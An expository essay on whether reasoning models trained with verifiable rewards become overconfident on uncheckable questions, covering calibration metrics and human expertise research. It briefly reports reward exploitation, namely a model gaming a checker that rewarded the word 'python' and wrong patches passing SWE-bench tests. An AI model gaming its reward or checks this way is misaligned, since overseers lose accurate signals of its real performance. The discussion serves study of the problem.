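# Calibration of reasoning models outside domains where feedback was reliable

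## What calibration means and how reasoning models are trained

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who assigns a probability of 80% to each of a hundred statements is well calibrated if about eighty of them are true. Meteorologists and statisticians have scored human forecasts this way since the mid-twentieth century. Researchers now apply the same test to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models can also assign probabilities to their answers.

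Many of the strongest language models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers produce this behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, attempts that reach the right answer receive a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Because millions of attempts have to be marked, developers rely on problems that a program can mark immediately, mostly in mathematics and code.

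Suppose such a model writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The checker accepts or rejects the proof within seconds. Then someone asks the model whether a cap on rents will reduce homelessness in their city over ten years. No program can check that answer. Ten years have to pass, other things will change in the meantime, and economists may still disagree about what the cap did. The model can write "90% likely" in either case. The question is whether training on proofs and programs makes that 90% too high when the subject is a rent cap, a diagnosis or an election.

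### Scoring a set of answers

A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence $p$, a share $p$ of the answers it gives at that level are right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of a collection of answers. A single wrong answer given with 90% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, because about one in ten such answers should be wrong. For $N$ answers, let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is overconfident if its average confidence $\bar c$ exceeds its average accuracy $\bar y$, and the amount of overconfidence is $\bar c - \bar y$.

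Here are ten invented answers, grouped by the confidence that the model attached to them.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | +15 points |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | +20 points |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 50% | −20 points |

Average confidence is 70% and six of the ten answers are right, so the model is overconfident by 10 points. That average conceals the bottom row, where confidence was too low. Expected calibration error (ECE) stops the rows from cancelling. It sorts answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the size of the gap in each bin $B_m$, and weights it by the bin's share of the answers:

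$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For the ten answers, this gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.18. The result depends on where the bin edges fall, and with so few answers it is mostly due to chance. Real studies use hundreds or thousands of answers.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

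$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten answers add up to 2.58, for a score of 0.258; lower is better. The squaring matters. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model reports $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. Honest reporting is therefore the best policy, and a score with this property is a proper scoring rule. The plain distance $|q - y|$ lacks the property: for any $p$ above one half, a forecaster does best under it by reporting 100%.

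Users care about which answers to double-check, but none of these numbers directly shows that. This is a matter of discrimination, usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 11 of them and ties in 8, so AUROC is (11 + 4)/24, or 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

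A model can be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model reports 60%, its average accuracy, for all ten answers, its ECE drops to zero and its AUROC drops to 0.5. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point about a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

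| Confidence attached to the ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first given (90, 70, 30%) | 0.18 | 0.258 | 0.625 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| Each group's true share (75, 50, 50%) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.625 |

The uninformative model beats the original on the Brier score because that score combines how well a model separates its answers with how well calibrated it is. Always giving the average scores 0.240. The original model's separation subtracts 0.015 from that, but its miscalibration adds 0.033. The third row keeps the subtraction and removes the addition. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, since it depends only on the order of the answers, and a model could add the same amount to every confidence without changing its score. A study that reports only one of these figures can therefore make a useless model look good or hide a useful model's overconfidence.

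### Three readings of one model's confidence

All of these formulas need a number $c_i$, and a language model does not supply just one. Researchers obtain it in three main ways.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it to state a number, such as "80%", after its answer. They can also use token probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, each with a probability, so the probability of the answer's tokens can serve as confidence. Or they can ask the model the same question twenty times. If fourteen of the twenty answers agree, confidence is 70%. As *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) also notes, this last method gives a wrong answer 100% confidence if the model makes the same mistake every time.

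Reasoning drives the second and third readings apart. The chance that a model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is an average over all the chains of thought $z$ that it might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, z).$$

Repeated sampling estimates the left-hand side. The token probability captures only the last factor, for the one chain the model sampled. That chain usually already contains the answer, and the final token just copies it. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found this in small Qwen3 models, where most answer tokens had a probability close to 1. A high token probability after a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model would reach the same answer again.

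Stated confidence can fail differently, by giving no indication of which answers are wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several paragraphs. The model got 63% right. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures it would get by stating 100% for every answer. Its answer-token probabilities were almost as inflated, with an ECE of 0.36, but had an AUROC of 0.72. They therefore carried information about which answers were wrong, and the confidence shown to the user reflected none of it. The problem is not limited to models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that ordinary chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when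 simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Confidence read from token probabilities is also fragile. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. They tested five open models, none in a reasoning mode, on four sets of questions. The answers' average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. With the bare question, the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. With the original prompt, they looked overconfident in all 20. AUROC also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence scored 0.702, so the choice of prompt can determine which measure looks better. A study that compares a model before and after training, but also changes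 the prompt, could find a shift in confidence that the training did not cause.

For questions like the one about the rent cap, fewer measures of confidence are available. A good answer runs to several paragraphs, so no single token's probability represents confidence in the whole answer, and twenty such answers will never match word for word. Often the only measures left are the model's stated confidence and the hedges in its prose. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that these are also what people act on, since users see the text and not the probabilities behind it.

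### Training on answers that a program can check

The standard way to train reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Chinese company DeepSeek described it in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero began as a base model, which had only learned to predict text. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a verifier marked all 512. For mathematics, the verifier compared the model's boxed final answer with the known solution, and for programming, it ran the code against test cases. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model earned a separate reward for following the required format.

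The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other fifteen to the same question. If four of the sixteen are right, training makes those four more probable and the other twelve less probable. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, the question provides no training signal. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, with more than five million marked answers, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

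This reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A lucky guess earns as much as a careful derivation. A wrong answer earns 0 however confident the model was in it, and so does declining to answer.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a problem suitable for this kind of training: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality. His counterexample is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test. Slow checking alone can rule a task out. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because each evaluation took too long, even though test suites could eventually have checked the results.

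Feedback on "verifiable" tasks is not always exact. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never pass a wrong answer, but they reject 7 to 14% of right ones, often over notation. Test suites tend to make the opposite error, passing wrong solutions. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed despite being known to be wrong. Even Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant.

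How much reward errors harm training depends on whether the model can exploit them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the reward on 40% of the questions, and the model's score on a standard mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", and true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

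Verifier errors also distort the measurement of calibration, because the $y_i$ in every formula above come from a checker too. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognise only 35 to 58% of the right answers on general science questions. If a perfectly calibrated model reports 80% confidence and the checker misses half of the right answers, measured accuracy is 40% and the model appears overconfident by 40 points. Since checkers get worse as questions move away from mathematics, a study that ignored their errors would report that overconfidence grows off-domain (on questions of a kind that the training reward did not cover) even if it did not.

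What counts as off-domain depends on what the training covered, and training mixes are broader than "mathematics and code". *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), from the software company JetBrains, gives the mix for its reasoning model as 28% mathematics, 22% code, 21% instruction following, 13% puzzles and other reasoning tasks, 12% use of software tools and 4% multiple-choice knowledge questions. The Allen Institute for AI used about 105,000 prompts to train the reasoning version of its open model, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Roughly half were mathematics and code, and a fifth were general chat. For the chat prompts, the reward was a score between 0 and 1 from another language model acting as judge, sometimes without a reference answer. Developers have also begun to reward open-ended answers using rubrics, which list explicit criteria for a judge model to apply. The reward then depends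 heavily on how good the judge is, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

A medical question may therefore be entirely outside one model's training and partly inside another's. Even the broader training mixes lack feedback on whether a treatment or a policy worked. A judge model can grade an essay on rent control within seconds, but the grade doesn't measure what happened where rent control was tried.

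### Four claims inside one hypothesis

The suspicion that RLVR makes models overconfident on questions whose answers can't be checked combines four claims, and evidence for one may not support another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outside researchers therefore have to test the claims, and their experiments mostly use smaller open models.

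1. **RLVR raises confidence relative to accuracy on the tasks it trains.** The comparison here is between one model before and after training, on the same new questions from the trained domain, with the same reading of confidence and the same prompt. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that models do become excessively confident in their wrong answers. The results of Yaldiz and colleagues are less tidy. When they trained their smallest model on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7% and ECE fell from 29.9 to 24.4 points. Calibration seems to have improved. But average confidence was about 97% before training and 98% after, so nearly all of the change came from accuracy. A model that starts at the ceiling can hardly become more confident, and it is a poor subject for testing this claim.

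2. **It does so off-domain as well.** The same before-and-after comparison applies, now on questions that the reward did not cover. This requires a published training mix or, better, a run that starts from a base model and uses mathematics alone. It also requires questions that have an answer by the time of the test, such as obscure facts, medical cases with a confirmed diagnosis, or forecasts of events that have since happened. Nobody can compute an ECE for questions that never resolve. Evidence about those is always an extrapolation from questions that did.

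3. **The off-domain rise is larger than harder questions alone would produce.** Imagine a model that reports 90% whatever the subject, and that gets 85% right in mathematics and 60% in medicine. It is overconfident by 5 points in one and by 30 in the other, yet its confidence never moved. People show a similar pattern, the hard-easy effect, without any reinforcement learning. The remedy is to match for difficulty: take mathematical and medical questions that the model gets right equally often, and see whether the medical ones still show more overconfidence. The model from before training should go through the same procedure, since a gap that was already there cannot be the work of RLVR.

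4. **The cause is a learned tendency to treat every question as one with a checkable answer, and not merely the absence of any penalty for confident errors.** Both explanations predict overconfidence after ordinary RLVR, so more measurements of ordinary RLVR cannot separate them. Researchers have to vary the reward and the questions independently.

Varying the reward means training two copies of a model on the same mathematics problems, one with the usual reward of 1 or 0 and one with a reward that also penalizes misplaced confidence, such as one based on the Brier score. If the penalty also removes overconfidence about medicine and policy, even though the model trained only on checkable problems, then the lack of a penalty caused most of the overconfidence. If it removes overconfidence only in mathematics, the learned tendency becomes more plausible, although the result would be the same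 if the model had learned calibration as a skill that didn't transfer.

Researchers can vary the questions by keeping the plain reward and replacing the mathematics with, for instance, forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known. These have right answers, but nobody could have derived them with certainty beforehand. If models from both runs are equally overconfident about policy, the checkability of the training problems did not cause the overconfidence.

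Work so far has mostly varied the training objective. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a range of reward schemes, some favouring overconfidence and some underconfidence, and in its experiments the models tended to err in the direction their scheme favoured. Yaldiz and colleagues kept the checkable questions but replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of the correct choice. The same small model, trained this way on 500 CommonsenseQA examples, had an ECE of 7.4 points, compared with 24.4 after RLVR. On a second set of questions that neither version had trained on, the figures were 4.6 and 11.5. Training on checkable questions therefore does not by itself produce an overconfident model. The comparison is confounded, however, because the imitating model answered directly while the RLVR model reasoned first,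 and a chain of thought alone pushes the token probability towards 1.

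## When human experts are well calibrated

People also get quick, clear feedback on some questions but give opinions on others without it. An engineer usually finds out soon whether a calculation was right, but a minister may never find out whether a reform worked. Psychologists have studied judgement under both kinds of feedback since the 1950s. Their results indirectly test the idea that practice on checkable problems leads to overconfidence elsewhere.

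Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions after considering a single option, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular, which means that cues the expert can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert also needs long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. A fire commander can learn the signs that a building is about to collapse, because such signs exist and the commander sees many fires. A trader can't learn to pick rising stocks from public information, because the price already reflects whatever that information is worth. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker and bridge, where a skilled player reliably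 finds favourable bets even though some of them lose.

Experts can feel sure even when these conditions are not met. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling did not fade. Kahneman and Klein write that confidence often depends on the consistency of the evidence rather than its quality. Redundant evidence is very consistent, so people trust it too much even when it is weak.

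The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if its feedback is clear and immediate, and wicked if the feedback is delayed, ambiguous or misleading. In his best-known example, an early twentieth-century physician felt the tongues of patients on a ward and repeatedly predicted which of them would develop typhoid. He didn't wash his hands, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, liken the kindest environment to a video game, with its fixed regularities, obvious cues, instant feedback and easy restarts. Reinforcement learning on mathematics fits that description well. The environment becomes wicked when the checker is faulty, as in the experiment where a checker rewarded any response containing the word "python".

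James Shanteau (1992) sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed. Mathematicians, chess masters, astronomers, test pilots and accountants did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. The successful professions tended to have predictable outcomes, good feedback and plenty of practice, and to judge things that did not change.

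All of this concerns accuracy, and calibration requires less. Even in a field too irregular to predict, a forecaster can stay calibrated by stating how often such forecasts come true. This requires a record of past results but no insight into the field, so feedback probably matters more than regularity for calibration.

### Weather, cards, pneumonia and politics

In many studies, people who say they are 90% confident are right only about 70% of the time, according to Larrick and Feiler. Weather forecasters are the famous exception. Murphy and Winkler (1977) found that it rained on 90% of the occasions when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain. Forecasters state a probability every day for an event whose definition never changes, and they learn the outcome within 24 hours.

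Keren (1987) found that experienced bridge players were also close to perfectly calibrated, and Johnson and Bruce (2001) found the same of people who bet on horses. Bridge players bid and bettors stake money before they know the outcome, and both soon learn whether they were right. Shanteau also lists mathematicians among successful experts, but a proof doesn't include an estimate of how likely it is to be correct. Mathematicians' feedback trains them to find right answers, but not necessarily to say how likely an answer is to be right.

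Medicine provides cues of fairly high validity, but the feedback is less consistent. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) asked physicians to estimate the probability that a patient had pneumonia after a physical examination. Physicians who make such estimates in daily practice may never see them scored. Larrick and Feiler point out that emergency doctors see the immediate result of a decision but often miss later ones, that subsequent treatment makes the results they do see harder to interpret, and that returning patients are a biased sample. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, cite studies that found clinicians overconfident in their diagnoses and oncologists overconfident in their forecasts of clinical trials.

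Philip Tetlock (2005) collected long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events from highly educated political experts. After fifteen years, their forecasts had proved no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers, and Kelly and Mandel count these experts among the overconfident. Kahneman and Klein attribute the failure to the environment, since large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast. That explains the poor accuracy but not the overconfidence, because an expert who knew that the task was impossible could have kept every probability close to the base rate. Late and ambiguous feedback is a better explanation for the overconfidence, as it lets an expert go on for years without learning how often such forecasts fail.

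### Good feedback in one field, judgement in another

For the hypothesis about RLVR, the right human comparison is an expert who had excellent feedback on one kind of question and then had to answer another kind. Tetlock's experts are the wrong comparison, even for a model that answers policy questions, because they never had good feedback on long-term forecasts.

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they consider it the rule. Shanteau put nurses, physicians and auditors on both of his lists. An auditor who is good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

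Kahneman attributes overconfidence partly to uneven feedback. Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get ample feedback on some tasks, typically short-term ones, and it supports their confidence. They also make long-term judgements that fail, but the evidence of those failures is delayed, sparse and ambiguous. The hypothesis about reasoning models is very nearly the same, with mathematics and code in place of the short-term tasks.

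In Klein's experience, by contrast, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. A structural engineer knows that some questions are for a chemical engineer. Kahneman and Klein associate this caution with professions that have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, so good feedback in one field does not always produce overconfidence in another. But each man's account rests on what he noticed over a long career. They report no calibration scores for either group of professionals, inside or outside their field, and nobody measured the same people before they became experts.

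### Whether calibration carries over to another task

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave participants 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. Participants chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. After each session they received their results, including a graph of confidence against accuracy and a Brier score, and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Participants did not learn the answers to individual questions, so they could improve only by changing how they assigned probabilities.

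Calibration improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment, with only three sessions, produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants had used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training.

Such fast learning could come from a simple adjustment. A person who finds out that their 90% answers are right 75% of the time can give lower numbers from then on, without getting any better at noticing which answers are doubtful. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff report evidence for this in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980). They retested 15 of the trained participants three months to a year later, on 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates. Twelve untrained people and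 eight calibration researchers and assistants, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, took the same test.

| Group | Answers right | Confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error (lower is better) | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | +5.7 points | 0.0118 | 0.37 |
| Trained | 67% | −2.9 points | 0.0055 | 0.30 |
| Researchers and assistants | 75% | −6.8 points | 0.0100 | 0.60 |

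Calibration error here is like ECE, but with each gap squared. Sensitivity compares how far average confidence and average accuracy fall between the easy and the hard half of the test:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\bar c_{\text{easy}} - \bar c_{\text{hard}}}{\bar y_{\text{easy}} - \bar y_{\text{hard}}}.$$

Ideal sensitivity is 1. At 0.30, confidence falls by only 6 points when accuracy falls by 20. The trained group had the best calibration on the test as a whole but was no better than untrained people at adjusting to hard questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the group may just have been lucky with the test's difficulty. They estimate that it would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test with about 63% right answers, which is close to the 67% it scored in its last round of training. The researchers had read the literature on overconfidence and overcorrected for it.

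If reasoning models also settle on a level of confidence that suits their training problems, they will be overconfident on any harder questions, including harder mathematics. Difficulty would then matter more than subject. Three experiments by Fischhoff and MacGregor (1982), summarised in Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, suggest that this is true of ordinary people. Participants predicted events of the coming month, such as elections and sports results, and stated their confidence. The researchers found almost no difference in calibration between these predictions and answers to factual questions of similar difficulty.

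Kelly and Mandel found a similar shift in the overall level of confidence among 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial calibration course of three to four hours. Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about city populations and gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. At first they were overconfident about the ranges, which were far too narrow, and underconfident about the statements. The course made the ranges much better but worsened the underconfidence. Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, because underconfidence about the statements offset the remaining overconfidence about the ranges. The analysts who improved most on one task did not tend to improve on the other (the correlation was −0.06). Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly lowered confidence. The study had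 no untrained comparison group, although the questions before and after were matched for difficulty or familiarity.

A general shift in confidence may transfer more widely than a skill does. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999) trained people with general-knowledge questions and then tested their eyewitness memory. The training reduced overconfidence about what they had seen, but did not improve their calibration scores or their discrimination. A shift in the opposite direction could plausibly make models overconfident outside the training domain, since training that raises confidence in mathematics could raise it everywhere.

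In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) asked 54 current and recent petroleum students for ranges that should contain the true value 80% of the time. Twenty-five of them received written feedback on their results in a general-knowledge test, along with advice such as giving wider ranges. On a second general-knowledge test, the share of their ranges that contained the true value rose from 42% to 59%. On a petroleum engineering test, it was 50%, almost the same as in the group without feedback. About half of the improvement seems to have carried over when measured from their own starting point, but none did when measured against the other group.

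However, about 72% of the comparison group had already learned about calibration, compared with 40% of the group that received feedback. Babadimas and colleagues also moved two people who had failed a quiz on the training material into the comparison group. Both groups began with similar scores, but the experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest transfer.

Two other studies had more favourable results. Adams and Adams (1961) trained people on a series of tasks and found that they also improved on a task they had not practised, though by less. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of generic training modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their Brier scores. The comparison relied on statistically matching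 students, so differences between the training groups could explain part of the effect.

Geopolitical forecasting tournaments give people longer practice on realistic questions. Participants assign probabilities to political and economic events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. *Developing expert political judgment*, a study of training and practice in such tournaments, criticises earlier work for relying on poorly motivated students, one-off tasks and training modules as short as 10 to 15 minutes. Kelly and Mandel cite Moore and colleagues (2017), who found that training with performance feedback was associated with better calibration, mainly through lower overconfidence. This is encouraging for policy questions that resolve within months, but it is weaker evidence that calibration transfers to other kinds of question, because the forecasters practised and were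 scored on the same broad kind.

### Which parts of the comparison hold for models

When calibration training fails to transfer, people remain roughly as overconfident on the new task as they were before. The hypothesis about RLVR requires a stronger effect, that training on checkable problems worsens calibration on other questions. No experiment above found this. The nearest case is the analysts who grew more underconfident, but that is the opposite error, and it appeared on a task their course had covered.

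The kind of feedback also differs. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain and then sees none gets feedback on that probability. RLVR usually rewards only the answer, so it gives no feedback on stated probabilities. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000), people judged works of art and received either feedback on their confidence or information about art history. Feedback on confidence reduced overconfidence and left discrimination unchanged. Information about art history improved discrimination but made people more overconfident. Learning a subject can therefore raise confidence faster than accuracy, although this result comes from the subject people had just learned and is little evidence about other subjects.

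An older experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) seems to contradict this, but an easier task could explain the whole improvement it found. They taught people to tell European from American handwriting, and calibration improved. Accuracy was also higher, at 71% among the people they taught and 51% among those they didn't.

RLVR resembles what psychologists call outcome feedback, which tells people whether each answer was right. Neither form of feedback in Stone and Opel's experiment was quite like this. Of the outcome feedback studies that Kelly and Mandel review, some found better calibration, one found that people overcorrected and became underconfident, and another found that hindsight made people more overconfident. Summaries of forecasters' performance also help only if they contain the right information. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability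 forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Feedback about calibration reduced overconfidence, but feedback about discrimination improved nothing.

Outcomes matter for a mathematical reason too. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, considered a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another. Suppose that the forecaster learns every earlier outcome before giving the next probability $p_t$. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected gap between the outcome $y_t$ and the forecast is then zero at every step:

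$$E[\,y_t - p_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\,] = 0.$$

The gaps should average out over a long series, so such a forecaster always expects to be calibrated. Without feedback, this holds for a set of similar events only if the forecaster regards them as independent. Suppose someone gives 70% to each of ten predictions about rent caps, and all ten depend on the same assumption about how landlords will respond. Either all ten will come true or none will, so the share of correct predictions can't be 70%. Language models usually don't see any outcomes during a test, so a handful of related policy questions can make a sensible model look badly overconfident or underconfident by chance.

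Models also get far more practice than the human participants did. The participants gave 2,200 answers over eleven sessions, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero received marks on more than five million. A model could therefore develop a strong habit that the participants never had time to form. Models aren't complete novices outside mathematics, because they start with a great deal of written knowledge about medicine and politics, much as a medical student begins with the results of thousands of past studies.

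Finally, experts choose their field and can often choose their questions within it. Klein's engineers send a stranger's problem to a colleague without losing reputation. But under the plain RLVR reward, a model gets zero whether it declines or answers wrongly, and users then ask it about everything. Choosing questions also affects measurements of calibration. Sharp and colleagues (1988) let people leave general-knowledge questions blank and excluded the blanks, more than a third of the total, from the analysis. Similarly, a weather forecaster's excellent record covers only the weather. A fair human baseline would have forecasters give probabilities for elections and diagnoses too, and would compare their results with those of other people who were equally accurate on the same questions.

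## The hard-easy effect in people and models

People are typically overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Because of this hard-easy effect, forecasters have to be compared at equal accuracy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff made the effect widely known in 1977, and *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes the experiments behind it.

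Across 16 experiments with two-answer questions, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were strongly correlated (0.91), so people noticed when questions got harder but didn't lower their confidence enough.

Most of these tests mixed easy and hard questions, and participants might have settled on one level of confidence for the whole test. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore gave 48 people only hard questions and 45 others only easy ones. The results were essentially the same as on the mixed tests. They also asked psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets and were equally well calibrated on both, so knowing a field did not help them judge the limits of their knowledge.

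The effect also appears in professional judgement. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1962 study by Stuart Oskamp, in which students, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists judged from personality-test results whether a patient was a psychiatric or a medical case. All three groups were generally overconfident but were underconfident on the easy cases, where they got 87% right and their average confidence was 83%.

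### A worked example

Suppose that a model's confidence follows its accuracy only halfway. If $a$ is its accuracy on a set of questions and $c$ is its average confidence, then

$$c = 0.8 + 0.5\,(a - 0.8), \qquad c - a = 0.5\,(0.8 - a).$$

The model is calibrated on average where it gets 80% right, underconfident on easier sets and overconfident on harder ones.

| Invented question set | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
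|---|---|---|---|
| Routine mathematics | 90% | 85% | −5 points |
| Harder mathematics | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| Policy | 50% | 65% | +15 points |

The same model goes from underconfident in the first row to overconfident in the last because its accuracy falls by 40 points and its confidence by only 20. On mathematics problems that it got right only half the time, it would be overconfident by 15 points, just as it is on policy. Higher overconfidence outside the domains where feedback was reliable is therefore not by itself evidence against RLVR.

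RLVR could even widen the gap in overconfidence between the two subjects without affecting policy answers. Suppose training raised the model's accuracy in mathematics from 70% to 90%, while its accuracy on policy stayed at 50%. Its overconfidence about policy would stay at 15 points, but in mathematics it would fall from +5 to −5, so the gap would double from 10 points to 20.

To harm calibration, training would have to change the formula. It might add 10 points to confidence at every level of accuracy. Or it might weaken the link between confidence and accuracy, for example by lowering the 0.5 to 0.2, which would make the model 74% confident on the policy questions and overconfident by 24 points. We would expect a weaker link if the model had learned to treat every question as having a checkable answer, because its confidence would respond less to how hard the question was.

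### Bias, noise or misleading questions

Psychologists disagree about why people's confidence varies less than their accuracy. Some blame faulty reasoning. People may search their memory for evidence that supports the answer they have already chosen. Or they may give too much weight to how striking the evidence is and too little to how reliable it is, as Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992.

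Random error could produce much of the same pattern. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, examined why one line of research kept finding underconfidence while another kept finding overconfidence. The two had analysed their data in opposite directions. People whose private sense of certainty is perfectly calibrated may still make random errors when they turn it into a number. The answers they mark 95% will then include many that they were less sure about, so fewer than 95% will be right and the people will look overconfident. If a researcher instead takes the answers that really had a 95% chance of being right, the same people will look underconfident, because there is little room above 95% and the errors will have pulled many of the stated numbers down.

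Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed overconfidence to how the questions were chosen. In their theory, someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger relies on a cue, such as whether only one of them has a team in the top football league. The city with the team was larger 91% of the time, so confidence of about 90% is reasonable. Quiz writers favor questions on which such cues fail, so confidence that suits ordinary questions is too high for a quiz. For example, almost everyone wrongly picks New York when asked whether New York or Rome is farther north.

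They tested this on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. On 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, the students got 52.9% right with average confidence of 66.7%. The students also compared the populations of 300 pairs of West German cities, formed from 25 cities chosen at random. On these they got 71.7% right with average confidence of 70.8%, so they were no longer overconfident.

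Griffin and Tversky objected that the random pairs were also easier, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain the result. The experiment could not rule this out. When Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions as hard as the general-knowledge ones, overconfidence returned. They took this to confirm that selecting questions causes overconfidence, but difficulty could explain it equally well.

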